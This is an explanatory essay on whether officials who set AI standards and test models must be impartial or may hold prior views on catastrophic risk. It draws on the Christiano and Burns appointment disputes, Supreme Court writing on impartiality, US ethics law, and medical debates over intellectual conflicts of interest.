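# Should officials who set AI standards be impartial, or may they hold prior views on risk?

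## Who sets AI standards, and two disputes over who should lead them

An AI standard is an agreed technical document on how to build, describe or test an artificial intelligence system. A standards body is any public or private organisation that writes agreed technical requirements, test methods or guidance. Since 2023 the United States, the United Kingdom and several other countries have also set up government institutes that test the most advanced AI models, often before the public can use them.

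This work needs people who know the models well, and many such people hold firm opinions on catastrophic AI risk, the possibility that AI causes mass death or a permanent loss of human control. Some think the risk is large, while others think it a distraction from harms that AI already causes. A prior view is an opinion about the size of a risk that an official held before taking up the work. People disagree on whether such a view should count against an official, as it might against a judge. Two appointments at the US institute, one in 2024 and one in 2026, led to public arguments about fitness for this work, though the objections in the two cases were quite different.

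### From guidance to law

Most standards have nothing to do with catastrophe. ACT's *Technical Standards and Artificial Intelligence*, a paper from an industry association, describes standards as collections of specifications for items or processes. They let a builder order a beam of the right size, or a car owner replace one part without replacing the rest of the engine. Some AI standards serve the same purpose. Digital Watch's *U.S. AI Standards Shaping the Future of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* reports a discussion in which AI companies presented protocols that connect AI systems to data sources, to one another and to payment systems. An engineer's opinion on human extinction hardly matters to a payment protocol, but it may matter a good deal to a standard that lists the dangers a developer should test for or defines what result counts as safe enough.

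AI standards work covers several activities, which differ mainly in who has to agree on a standard and what happens to companies that ignore it.

Voluntary guidance is advice from a public body that companies may follow or ignore. The best-known American example is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released in January 2023. The Federation of American Scientists writes in *Emerging Technology* that governments can draft such "soft law" quickly and that companies that help write it have less reason to fight it, but that it carries no legal penalty. A company that departs from the voluntary risk assessment framework of Executive Order 14409, for instance, risks only public scrutiny and damage to its reputation. The Federation adds that the process of making voluntary standards can be opaque, which gives outsiders another reason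 to ask who wrote them.

A committee writes a consensus standard by negotiating the text until no important party maintains its opposition. Companies can ignore the standard, but it carries weight because it has survived objections from competitors, governments and users. According to Digital Watch, the US institute's Agent Standards Initiative aims for voluntary standards of this kind for the security, identity and authorisation of AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own.

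A model evaluation tests one particular model, for example to find out whether it can break into a protected network or help a novice make a pathogen. A standard may prescribe how to run the test, but at present evaluators mostly devise their own methods. Even a test that produces a number therefore depends on somebody's idea of what could go wrong. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies the evaluation of agents, gave the Associated Press an example in *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Earlier methods checked only whether an agent had booked the right flight. An evaluator who does not check every step will miss a serious mistake that leaves the final booking correct.

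Binding rules are laws backed by penalties, such as the European Union's AI Act. According to WKNO's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026), the US Congress has passed no law that broadly regulates the use or development of AI, although some states, including California, have enacted their own measures. The Associated Press contrasts this with car safety, where one federal agency crash-tests cars, analyses and publishes the data, and sets national standards based on it.

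In American AI policy, different bodies carry out these steps. In June 2026, the Commerce Department restricted exports of two models from the AI company Anthropic. The government's own testers seem to have examined one of them only days before, and their findings had little influence on the decision, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The article also notes that neither federal agencies nor AI companies are legally required to listen to those testers.

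The boundaries between these activities can shift. In Europe, a "harmonised" standard is one that a European committee drafted at the Commission's request and the Commission then accepted. A company that follows such a standard is legally presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the law, so a voluntary standard has much of the effect of a binding one. In the United States, the draft Great American AI Act would have had the national testing institute license the private organisations that audit AI models. The test methods people write today may therefore come to have nearly the force of law.

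### The bodies

NIST is an agency of the US Commerce Department. Its mission is to promote American innovation and industrial competitiveness through measurement science, standards and technology. It has no general power to regulate. *The International AI Standards Landscape* (2026), a set of slides from NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, also lists "pre-standardization" work on AI, the technical groundwork that precedes a formal standard.

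The US institute that tests advanced AI models is part of NIST and has had three names in three years. The Biden administration founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, to carry out the Commerce Department's duties under an executive order on AI. President Trump repealed that order within hours of taking office in January 2025. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in line with the president's preferred term for AI.

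The institute's mandate changed along with its name. It was founded to support "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, and it worked with more than 200 academic institutions, companies and allies on benchmarks for assessing risk. In a June 2025 statement quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), Lutnick told the institute to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". He also told it to look for malign foreign influence in adversaries' AI systems and to defend American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. In July 2026 the institute still described its work as measuring "demonstrable risks", according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*.

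The word "demonstrable" means that the mandate favours dangers a tester can show in a present-day model over dangers inferred from where the technology is going. Permanent loss of human control has usually been treated as an inferred danger. The mandate does not exclude catastrophe, since an attack with a biological weapon could kill on a catastrophic scale. Lutnick thus settled part of the argument over which risks deserve attention before any individual scientist brought an opinion to the job.

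CAISI is small. The Associated Press puts its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Transformer puts CAISI's funding at about $15 million for 2026, because it includes half of a two-year government loan, and says the British body has almost six times as much. Both comparisons imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million. In an organisation this small, the choice of one or two senior people can determine much of what it tests.

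The British counterpart is the AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Fortune (2025) reported at the time that the institute would gain a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office, and would stop monitoring societal risks. It also reported that the institute no longer appeared to focus on AI "running amok". Like CAISI, the institute has no direct regulatory powers, though in Transformer's assessment it has more influence within its own government than CAISI does.

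The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises providers of general-purpose AI models under the AI Act. Unlike the American and British institutes, it has a law to enforce.

Two sets of committees write formal consensus standards. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) run a joint subcommittee on AI in which national standards bodies take part and vote. Their European equivalents, CEN and CENELEC, have a joint committee that drafts the harmonised standards for the AI Act.

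### Four roles

Calling all these people "officials who set standards" hides large differences in what they decide and in how they got the job.

A political head, such as a minister or cabinet secretary, takes office to carry out a government's programme, and sharing the government's opinions is part of the qualification. In October 2026, for example, President Trump named Jay Clayton, then director of national intelligence, to lead a new White House "Super Intelligence Force". According to WKNO, Clayton had told an interviewer the month before that the technology was a national security issue and that he did not think any American should regard a pause in its development as a good strategy. He had therefore declared a view on how to respond to AI risk before he was named, which is compatible with a political post.

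Career scientists stay on when governments change. They design measurements, run tests and write up the results, and others rely on their work because of its methods. NIST's reputation depends largely on these scientists.

Outside advisers can only make recommendations. David Sacks, a technology investor who was Trump's first AI czar, now co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which Trump has commissioned to write a report on AI risks. He too has declared views. WKNO reports that he backed the warnings from the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI and the idea of a slowdown, but told them to stop pretending they needed anyone's permission for one.

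Committee members are experts who negotiate the text of a standard together in a body such as ISO or CEN, and no member can write it alone. They are often employed by a company, university or ministry with an interest in the outcome.

Both of the disputed American appointments combined features of these roles. In each case, a department under a political head chose an outsider for a post whose daily work was scientific. This helps explain the disputes, because people who saw the post as scientific expected the detachment of a career scientist, while those who saw the appointment as political expected agreement with the administration.

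### Paul Christiano, 2024

In March 2024 the technology news site VentureBeat reported an "internal crisis" at NIST, where staff members and scientists had threatened to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano to an important, non-political position at the new institute. Christiano is a computer scientist who had worked on making AI systems follow human intentions. The article connected him with effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do the most good, and with longtermism, the view that the long-term future of humanity deserves priority. NIST employees reportedly feared that these associations could compromise the institute's objectivity and integrity. The appointment reportedly came directly from Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, and one source alleged that the department had rushed it through without telling anybody.

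The evidence for all this is thin. VentureBeat relied on "at least two sources with direct knowledge of the situation", whom it did not name, and it did not say whether they worked at NIST. It gave no number for the employees who had threatened to leave and quoted no letter or internal message. Raimondo, Christiano and Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's director, had not replied when the article appeared. VentureBeat also wrote that many people saw effective altruism as having become "cult-like", which is a harsh frame for a story about one man's job. The report could still be true, since NIST scientists may well have been angry, and people who fear for their jobs have good reason to speak anonymously. But the article is evidence only that someone within or near NIST objected, and not much evidence of how widely staff shared the objection.

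In the same article, Divyansh Kaushik, then at the Federation of American Scientists, defended Christiano. He said that Biden's executive order specifically called for the institute to work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, and that Christiano was "extremely qualified" for such tasks. In a social media post, he added that hiring quickly deserved celebration because the order's deadlines required it.

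Kaushik also had reservations. He said NIST had always done "methodical measurement research that is highly grounded" and that an evaluation programme for "hypothetical risks" was new to the agency, so he understood its scientists' apprehension. If one appointment drove out NIST's best people, he hoped the secretary would reconsider it. He was worried more about method than opinion. A measurement institute needs a quantity it can define and measure repeatedly, and in early 2024 there was no agreed way to measure how close a model was to causing a catastrophe.

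Raimondo went ahead with the appointment in April 2024, when the Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* named Christiano head of AI safety, one of seven people in the institute's leadership. He was to design and conduct tests of frontier models, the most advanced ones, focusing on capabilities that bear on national security. He would also contribute guidance on how to run such tests and reduce the risks they revealed. According to the announcement, he had led the language model alignment team at OpenAI and pioneered reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. He had also founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, and launched a project for independent testing of frontier models that later became part of the evaluation group METR.

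This record complicates Kaushik's defence. Christiano's degrees are in mathematics and computer science, and nothing in the announcement suggests expertise in weapons or pathogens. He did have experience in testing AI models for dangerous abilities, which very few people had in 2024, and he had acquired it because he was worried about those abilities.

Coverage of the April appointment often gave his opinion as a single number, a "50 percent" chance of doom. VentureBeat's article has no such figure. It goes back to a podcast interview in 2023, in which Christiano spoke loosely of something like an even chance of doom soon after AI reaches human level. In April 2023 he also published a short statement, *My views on "doom"*, which separates outcomes that the headline number lumps together:

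- He put the probability of an AI takeover at 22 percent.
- He put at 20 percent the probability that most humans die within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete.
- He put at 46 percent the probability that humanity has irreversibly messed up its future within the same ten years.

Only the last of these is near 50 percent, and it is the broadest. It includes futures in which people survive and AI systems never seize control, but humanity has made some other irreversible mistake. For the outcomes most readers would call "doom", his estimate was less than half the reported figure. He also called the numbers best guesses and warned that they could change from day to day.

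Even after the correction, a one-in-five chance that most people die is an alarming estimate by any ordinary standard. Someone who thinks such a view disqualifies an official is unlikely to change their mind because the figure is 20% rather than 50%. But the correction does show that a single number is a poor description of what a person believes. A critic who argues that Christiano's belief would distort his tests needs to specify which belief they mean.

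Christiano stayed in his post after the controversy and after the administration that appointed him left office. In July 2026, eighteen months into Trump's second term and a year after Lutnick changed the mandate, Transformer still described him as head of AI safety and counted him among the strongest technical talent in Washington.

### Collin Burns, 2026

The second dispute, over who should direct CAISI, lasted days. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, and replaced him that same month with Chris Fall, who had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science during the first Trump administration. Accounts differ on how far Burns's appointment got, who removed him and why.

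Mitchell (2026) gave the account closest to the Commerce Department's own in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, an article for the conservative news outlet the Daily Signal. Citing unnamed sources, she reported that Burns was still "in the onboarding process" when the department selected Fall. A Commerce official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. The department's spokesman praised Fall's scientific leadership. Neither explained why the department dropped Burns.

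The Washington Post gave a different account. According to MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, the Post reported that Burns had been director, that officials asked him to resign, and that he was removed after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. Transformer also reported that the White House stepped in "just four days into his tenure", and attributed the move partly to the administration's antipathy toward Anthropic. The Associated Press wrote in November that the institute's director had been "hired and then fired within days".

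Burns had most likely formally started work but had not had time to do anything, so the accounts of whether he had started may conflict less than they seem to. A new official can spend the first four days on forms and briefings, and a department that wants to play down a dismissal will prefer to call this onboarding. According to a note at the foot of Mitchell's article, an earlier version said that Burns "would leave" the institute, which implies that he had joined it. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) nonetheless repeated the onboarding account in July.

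The disagreement over the reason matters more. Commerce has not given one publicly, so the Anthropic explanation rests on press reports with unnamed sources. It fits the circumstances well, since Anthropic had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth had declared the company a "supply chain risk to national security". Mitchell herself said the hiring would have been significant because of that dispute. Transformer's description of Burns as "highly respected" warrants some caution because the outlet's main funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation with long-standing ties to effective altruism, but its account of the removal agrees with the Post's.

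Burns's supporters also claimed that he had given up his Anthropic equity to take the job. If so, that removes the most obvious financial objection to him. The claim comes from Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on emerging technology who took a job at OpenAI in June 2026 (Page 2026, *Two Drinks with. . . The Trump Adviser Headed to OpenAI*). Ball had worked on AI policy in the administration and may well have known the facts, but he was speaking about another man's finances. Neither the Commerce statements nor Mitchell's article mentions equity. The claim is plausible, but confirming it would take a statement from Burns or a government ethics filing.

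Fall's tenure was also short. On 20 July 2026 the Commerce Department confirmed that he was resigning after three months, and gave no reason. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary. The department's April statement had not suggested this, and said that Fall would serve as "the next Director". Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University who had become director of NIST on 30 June, took over from Fall as acting director. Commerce expected to announce a permanent successor within weeks.

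On 8 November 2026, the Associated Press reported that CAISSI still had no permanent leader. By then the institute had also stopped publishing its evaluations, and its officials were reporting informally to a White House office. Raman was still running the institute alongside the rest of NIST.

### Four objections that people run together

Christiano and Burns both came from the small world of AI safety research, but the complaints against them were of different kinds. Each complaint needs to be assessed on its own evidence, not as part of one dispute over whether such people belong in government.

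One complaint is that Christiano believes AI could kill most people, an outcome for which he has published a probability. Such a belief can be right or wrong, and its holder can revise it when the evidence changes. The same complaint would apply to an official who was certain that there was no risk. The complaint played no visible part in Burns's removal, as none of the accounts of it mentions his opinions on catastrophic risk.

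According to VentureBeat, NIST staff feared Christiano's association with effective altruism and longtermism. The article does not report that they objected to any particular estimate of risk. Membership of a movement is only indirect evidence of a person's beliefs or loyalties. A scientist can fear AI catastrophe without any connection to effective altruism, and effective altruists disagree about the danger.

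If the Post and Transformer are right, the objection to Burns was that he had worked at Anthropic, and the administration was in a fight with Anthropic and did not want somebody from that company in the post. This is nearly the reverse of the usual worry about such a tie, which is that an official will go easy on former colleagues whose products he now has to test. Officials' treatment of OpenAI supports this reading. Burns had worked there too, and Christiano had led a team there, yet no account of either dispute presents OpenAI as the problem. Excluding every former employee of an AI company would have ruled out both men, along with a large share of the people who know how to test a frontier model.

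The last complaint is about money. Equity in Anthropic would have given Burns a personal interest in how Anthropic and its competitors did on the institute's tests, whatever he believed about AI and however fair he meant to be. It is also easier to establish whether an official owns shares than to establish the official's state of mind, and the official can give up the shares before starting work.

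## What impartiality means, and how a belief differs from a conflict of interest

People who say that someone with strong views on AI risk cannot be impartial may mean several different things. The most useful way to distinguish them comes from a case about elected judges. Minnesota barred judicial candidates from announcing their views on disputed legal or political issues. Gregory Wersal, who was running for the state's supreme court, sued, and in 2002 the US Supreme Court struck down the rule 5–4 in *Republican Party of Minnesota v. White*.

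Minnesota had defended the rule as protecting its judges' impartiality. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority, complained that the term was not defined in the briefs, the lower court's decision or the state's code of judicial conduct. His opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, sets out three possible meanings.

### Three senses of impartiality

Impartiality, in its traditional sense, means being even-handed between the parties. A judge applies the law in the same way to every litigant. For someone who tests AI models, the parties are usually developers, so an impartial tester gives a model from Anthropic the same tests and the same pass mark as a model from OpenAI or Meta.

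"Impartial" can also mean having no preconception about the issue. Scalia said that this kind of impartiality would give each side an equal chance of persuading the judge on the law. He did not think a state had a compelling reason to require it, since it is almost impossible to find a judge without preconceptions about the law. A standards official who was impartial in this sense would have no opinion on how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe.

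The remaining sense is open-mindedness, which allows a judge to hold an opinion as long as he considers arguments against it and remains open to persuasion. This gives a litigant "at least some chance" of winning the point, though perhaps a smaller chance than the other side. Scalia accepted that open-mindedness may well be desirable in judges, but the Court did not decide the question. He did not believe Minnesota had adopted its rule to promote open-mindedness, since a candidate could state an opinion until the day before he entered the race and repeat it once he had won.

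An official can be impartial in one of these senses but not in another. Suppose a tester believes that advanced AI will probably kill most people, and runs the same demanding tests on every model she receives. She has a preconception, but she favours no company. Scalia made a similar point about judges who have taken a public stand on a legal question. A party arguing the other side will probably lose, but so would anyone else who argued it. An official who thinks it dangerous to publish a model's weights (the numbers needed to run a copy) will be stricter with companies that publish them, but she is still even-handed if she would be just as strict with any other company that did so.

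Another official might have no opinion on the risk of catastrophe but hold a grudge against one developer. Collin Burns's removal also concerned a particular company, since the reported reason was his time at Anthropic. An official can also lack an open mind without having any preconception. One who signs whatever text his minister wants may never have formed a view on AI risk, but no developer or critic can persuade him.

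### Rehnquist on the blank mind

Scalia drew part of his argument from an earlier memorandum by William Rehnquist. In 1972 the Supreme Court heard *Laird v. Tatum*, a challenge to the government's domestic surveillance. Rehnquist had publicly stated his understanding of the law on the subject while at the Justice Department, before he joined the Court, and the plaintiffs asked him to withdraw. He refused and explained why in the memorandum, which is available on Justia.

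He argued that most justices join the Court in middle age, after a career in the law, and that it would be extraordinary if they had never given an opinion on a constitutional question. Proof that a new justice had no views on the Constitution "would be evidence of lack of qualification, not lack of bias". He added that chance often determines whether the public knows a justice's opinions. A senator or an official has had to state them, while a private lawyer may have kept them to himself. A rule against people who have stated their opinions publicly would therefore favour those whose opinions are not on record.

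Rehnquist had precedents in earlier justices who sat in cases on matters they had dealt with before joining the Court. Hugo Black played a leading part in writing the Fair Labor Standards Act as a senator, and later sat in the case that upheld it. Felix Frankfurter helped draft a law on labour disputes as a professor, and later wrote the Court's opinion in a leading case on its meaning. Robert Jackson brought a preconception to one case, having decided exactly the same question as Attorney General, but argument persuaded him to take the other side.

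According to Rehnquist, nobody had criticised Black for judging his own statute. Two colleagues had implicitly criticised him for sitting in one of the later cases, but their objection was that his former law partner was arguing it. Rehnquist also quoted the legal scholar John Frank's summary of the Court's practice, which was that justices withdrew when they had "a dollar interest", were related to a party or a lawyer, or had dealt with the same matter in an earlier job, and generally for no other reason.

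The memorandum has obvious weaknesses. Rehnquist was ruling on his own impartiality, and his was one of the five votes by which the government won. Oregon State University's *Actors in the Judicial Process* describes widespread criticism of his decision, which helped prompt Congress to amend the recusal law in 1974. Rehnquist conceded that fair-minded judges might disagree with him. He was also writing about opinions on law, whereas the size of AI risk is a question of fact and prediction, on which a person can turn out to be wrong.

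The argument about qualification still applies fairly well. If a scientist had spent years testing frontier models and claimed to have no idea whether they were dangerous, a minister would have reason to doubt her competence. But this justifies only having an opinion. It does not establish how confident the opinion may be, or how far it may go beyond the evidence. Rehnquist also distinguished sharply between statements made before and after nomination. A nominee who announces how he would decide a particular question raises the suspicion that he is doing so to get the job. A candidate to lead a testing institute would deserve the same suspicion if he told the minister in advance what the tests would find.

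### What US ethics law reaches

The American rules on conflicts of interest concern an official's circumstances, above all financial ones. The central statute, section 208 of title 18 of the US Code, makes it a crime for a federal employee to take part "personally and substantially" in a "particular matter" in which he knows he has a financial interest. The American Medical Association (2019) cites a further condition from the regulations, that the matter must have a "direct and predictable effect" on that interest.

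The ban covers the official's own holdings and the interests of a spouse, a minor child, a business partner, an organisation he serves as a director or employee, and anyone with whom he is negotiating a job. The National Academies' *Ensuring Committee Integrity*, a chapter of a 1992 report on the scientists who advise the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), discusses the statute in detail. In an appendix to it, the legal scholar Richard Merrill notes that even one share, or a $100 fee for a speech, is a prohibited interest under the prevailing interpretation.

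So broad a ban needs exceptions, and the statute provides three:

- The official who made the appointment may grant a waiver on finding that the interest is "not so substantial" that it is likely to affect the employee's integrity.
- The Office of Government Ethics may exempt whole classes of interest as too remote or too small to matter.
- For members of advisory committees only, the appointing official may decide that the need for a member's services outweighs the potential conflict.

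The conflict remains after a waiver is granted. According to the 1992 chapter, the waiver acknowledges the conflict and lifts the criminal liability for taking part despite it. Promises based on section 208 are routine in technology policy. An ethics agreement for the post of US Chief Technology Officer, published by the Office of Government Ethics, commits the official to stay out of any matter in which he has such a conflict unless he obtains a written waiver or qualifies for an exemption.

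A separate regulation, 5 CFR 2635.502, covers ties that may involve no current financial interest. It applies to matters involving specific parties and lists "covered relationships", including those with close relatives, anyone who employed the official within the past year, and organisations in which the official is active. If a reasonable person who knew the facts would question the official's impartiality, the official should stay out of the matter unless the agency authorises participation. *FDA Issues New Guidance on Conflict of Interest*, from RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, describes how the FDA screens its advisers' finances and then looks for these "appearance issues".

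The one-year rule applies only to matters involving specific parties. A scientist at an AI testing institute who left a developer six months ago would normally need permission to test that developer's newest model, but she could help write testing guidance for the whole industry, including her former employer, without triggering the rule. If she still held shares in the company, section 208 could stop her from doing either, because a rule for one industry can also count as a "particular matter".

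Section 208 does not mention opinions. An official's duties under the statute depend only on what the official and their family own and whom they work for, whether the official is sure that AI will kill everyone or finds the idea absurd. According to a note in the regulation, nothing in it suggests that employees should stay out of a matter because of their political, religious or moral views. But under the regulation, employees should also consider circumstances that it does not list, which leaves an agency some room to consider opinions. The FDA tried to use that room in 2016. Its draft guidance on appearance issues covered "intellectual conflicts" for the first time, according to *When is a point of view a conflict of interest?* (Lenzer, 2016).

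The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, has distinguished conflicts of interest from beliefs. Its *Decisional Officials' Participation in Rulemaking Proceedings* (1980) recommends that officials withdraw from a rulemaking that could distinctively favour their own finances, and that new officials observe a flexible "cooling off" period in matters that affect their last employer. A non-financial interest should raise the question of exclusion only if it is identifiable, significant and likely to be substantially affected by the outcome. Membership of an association would not ordinarily be enough, and stating an opinion on policy is no ground for exclusion at all. By these standards, Paul Christiano's association with effective altruism, which reportedly alarmed staff at NIST, would not have kept him out of a rulemaking. The recommendation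 is only advice, however, and agencies may set stricter standards.

### A point of view at the National Academies

The National Academies, private institutions that advise the US government on science, appoint thousands of experts to committees every year. Their guidance distinguishes opinions from conflicts of interest more plainly than the law does. In 2016 they wrote that a conflict "means something more than individual bias". The person must have an interest, ordinarily financial, that the committee's work could directly affect. The Academies don't treat a point of view as a conflict, and they expect committee members to have one.

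The National Academies' *Policy on Composition and Balance, Conflicts of Interest, and Independence for Committees* (2021) treats beliefs and conflicts of interest differently. A financial conflict excludes a candidate unless the Academies cannot find another available person who has the necessary expertise and no conflict, and they publish any exception. The policy ignores diversified funds and single assets worth less than $15,000, but sets no minimum for income. Neither a strongly held view nor close association with a group that has taken a strong position excludes a candidate who "remains open to new learning" that could change their view. In Scalia's terms, the Academies require open-mindedness but not a lack of preconceptions.

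The policy also states that finding a conflict is not a judgement on a person's behaviour or character. This gives a financial rule another advantage over a rule about beliefs. An institute can ask a scientist to sell her shares without accusing her of anything, but it would be hard to tell her she is closed-minded without offending her.

The Academies have always recognized that conviction can be harmful in some cases. The 1992 chapter discusses "intellectual bias", meaning that a committee member is so convinced of the right answer, or so closely identified with one side, that he cannot be, or appear to be, open-minded about the matter. The chapter distinguishes this from financial conflict, but still recommends that the FDA ask advisers about their public positions and exclude a member who has shown a lack of objectivity on an issue. The committee might then invite him to give his views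 as a guest.

Even an institution that clearly distinguishes interests from opinions can miss conflicts that people do not disclose. The watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO, 2021) argued that undisclosed conflicts had compromised the value of the Academies' advice. Its example was a report on drug pricing that had cost taxpayers $1.2 million.

### The medical dispute over intellectual conflicts

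People in medicine have long argued over whether a strong opinion should itself count as a conflict of interest. The people who write clinical guidelines tell other doctors which treatments to use, and some of them have spent their careers defending one of those treatments.

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes guidelines for the British health service, has taken a broad view of what counts as an interest. *Managing Conflicts of Interest*, a study of its guidelines programme, reproduces a code that lists "personal non-pecuniary interest" as a category. This includes even a clear opinion on whether a treatment works, or is worth its cost, that someone reached as the conclusion of a research project. It also includes a public statement on the matter that people could reasonably see as prejudicial to an objective reading of the evidence. Christiano's published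 probabilities of an AI takeover would arguably count as this kind of statement.

One reason for such breadth is that publishing an opinion can give a person a stake in it. *The Infectious Diseases Society of America Lyme guidelines*, an article on a disputed set of guidelines, notes that researchers who cite their own work in a guideline may help their later funding and their careers. It also cites a report warning that people who have staked a career on a theory will resist the conclusion that it has no merit. Wiersma, Kerridge and Lipworth (2018), in *Dangers of neglecting non-financial conflicts of interest in health and medicine*, find no meaningful conceptual distinction and few practical differences between financial and non-financial conflicts, and they want institutions to consider both carefully.

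Bero and Grundy (2016), in *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest*, begin with a Scottish lawsuit. In 2005 a judge ruled against a lifelong smoker who had sued Imperial Tobacco. The judge considered the company's well-paid expert witnesses less biased than the smoker's unpaid ones, who had dedicated their careers to research on the subject. Bero and Grundy think the case shows how treating commitment to a subject as a conflict of interest draws attention away from money.

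They start from a definition by the Institute of Medicine, in which a conflict is a set of circumstances that creates a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence judgement about a primary one. They then offer three rules of thumb for recognising a conflict:

- It is possible, at least in theory, to eliminate it. A researcher can sell shares but cannot separate herself from her training.
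- It pushes judgement in a consistent direction. Commercial sponsorship tends to favour the sponsor, whereas a scientist who wants fame can seek it on either side of a question.
- Its influence can spread far beyond one person. An industry that pays for research can distort a whole field, as tobacco companies did with research on second-hand smoke.

These rules are harder to apply to AI. Officials can abandon a belief in response to evidence, but they cannot undo a past consultancy, which most people would still want to know about. Even if the direction of opinion is unpredictable across all scientists, it may be quite predictable for one of them. Anyone who has read Christiano's estimates can guess which way he would lean on a borderline result.

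The definition gives Bero and Grundy a stronger argument than the rules do. The primary interest of an AI tester is to find out how dangerous a model is. Her belief about the danger is an early, possibly bad, answer to that question, and it serves no second goal. Shares do create a second goal, because their owner gains from one result whether or not it is true. Reputation is still a worry, because a scientist who has become famous for predicting disaster, or for mocking the prediction, has something to gain from being proved right. Wiersma and colleagues have a point there, but the stake they identify is separate from the opinion, since a scientist who has never published the same opinion can hold it without that stake.

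Bero and Grundy also cite an analysis of cases in which experts were excluded from FDA advisory committees because of "intellectual conflicts of interest". Each exclusion led to a decision that favoured industry, and none of the excluded experts had supported the product. Bero and Grundy do not give the number of cases, and the drugs may have deserved approval, but the pattern should worry anyone who wants to apply such a rule to AI. People easily recognise an estimate that AI is likely to kill most people as a strong view, but they may not notice that assuming the danger is negligible is just as much a view.

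Instead of excluding people, they propose that panel members write statements describing their background and how it might influence their work, and that organisers seek out people with contrasting opinions. They would treat financial conflicts more strictly. The chair would have none, fewer than half of the members would have any, and those with a relevant conflict would leave the room.

*Understanding “interests”*, a 2025 paper on the history of the idea, reports that researchers have studied the effects of non-financial conflicts of interest less than those of financial ones, but finds growing evidence that non-financial conflicts can also cause problems.

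### What FDA votes show about money

FDA advisory committees are an unusual setting in which the effect of financial ties can be measured, because members vote on individual products and must disclose their interests. *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) compared the votes and reported interests of 1,379 drug committee members over fifteen years to test whether members' votes favoured companies they had ties to.

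The answer depended on the kind of tie. Her results are odds ratios, which compare the odds that members with a tie voted for the sponsor (the company seeking approval) to the odds for members without one. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference.

| Member's financial tie | Odds ratio for a vote in the sponsor's favour | Illustration: share voting for the sponsor, if members without ties split evenly |
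|---|---|---|
| To the sponsor and also to its competitors | 1.16 | about 54% |
| Seat on an advisory board of the sponsor alone | 4.97 | about 83% |

Committee members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors were not significantly more likely to support the sponsor than members with no ties, but those who sat on an advisory board for the sponsor alone were far more likely to. A plausible explanation is that a scientist who works for several rival companies has no strong reason to please any one of them. If so, the number of members with "industry ties" would be a poor guide to how a committee will vote.

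Cooper and Riskind (2019), in *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, found a consistent but weak link between conflicts and votes for approval when they used the FDA's narrow measure of conflicts. With a broader measure, the link was negative. Members' expertise predicted their votes better than conflicts did. When an act of Congress in effect excluded members with conflicts, the average expertise of the committees fell sharply and votes for approval rose, whereas one would expect them to fall if conflicts had been driving approvals. The wider literature is small. *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, a systematic review that searched up to November 2024, found eighteen eligible studies, including studies of how common conflicts are as well as of their effects.

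None of this measures the effect of beliefs. Pham-Kanter had data on members' finances and votes, but not on what they thought of a drug before a company paid them. A company presumably prefers scientists who already like its products for its advisory board. Some voting members with such ties might therefore have voted the same way without being paid, in which case the tie was partly a sign of an opinion. Her study doesn't show whether strong opinions are harmless or distort votes as money may. It supports the narrower conclusion that an exclusive tie to the company under review is a warning sign.

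### Four officials

The distinction between a belief and a conflict of interest is easiest to apply to an official who holds shares in an AI company. Section 208 forbids her to take part in testing that company's models without a waiver or an exemption, whatever she thinks of the risk. The direction of the bias is less obvious than it is with medicines, because a shareholder in a company that sells itself on safety might gain from a strict standard that its rivals would fail. If she also sincerely believes that AI is dangerous, she has two reasons to support that standard, and outsiders could not tell which one moved her unless she sold the shares.

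Suppose she has sold her shares, as Burns's supporters said he had given up his Anthropic equity, and no longer has a financial interest. If she worked for the company, the one-year rule on former employers may still keep her away from its models for a time, and section 208 would apply again if she had been promised a job to return to. The Academies would make her disclose the past employment for five years. Merrill's 1992 appendix distinguishes an interest whose value depends on a company's future success from a payment already received. A past payment can influence a person mainly through the hope of another, which he thinks is weaker than the fear of losing current support. After the sale, she still has her loyalty to old colleagues, which could affect her even-handedness, and whatever beliefs about AI she held when she worked there.

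An official whose earlier research was funded by a foundation with a declared view on AI risk is a harder case. Section 208 will seldom apply, since the grant is over and the foundation may have no financial interest in a testing standard. The one-year rule will seldom apply either, because a foundation is rarely a party to a model test. The Academies' policy does cover this official, because it requires disclosure of ties from the past five years to any organisation that has taken a public position on an issue central to the committee's work. These ties include research support, unless the funder awarded it on merit and placed no restrictions on the research or its publication.

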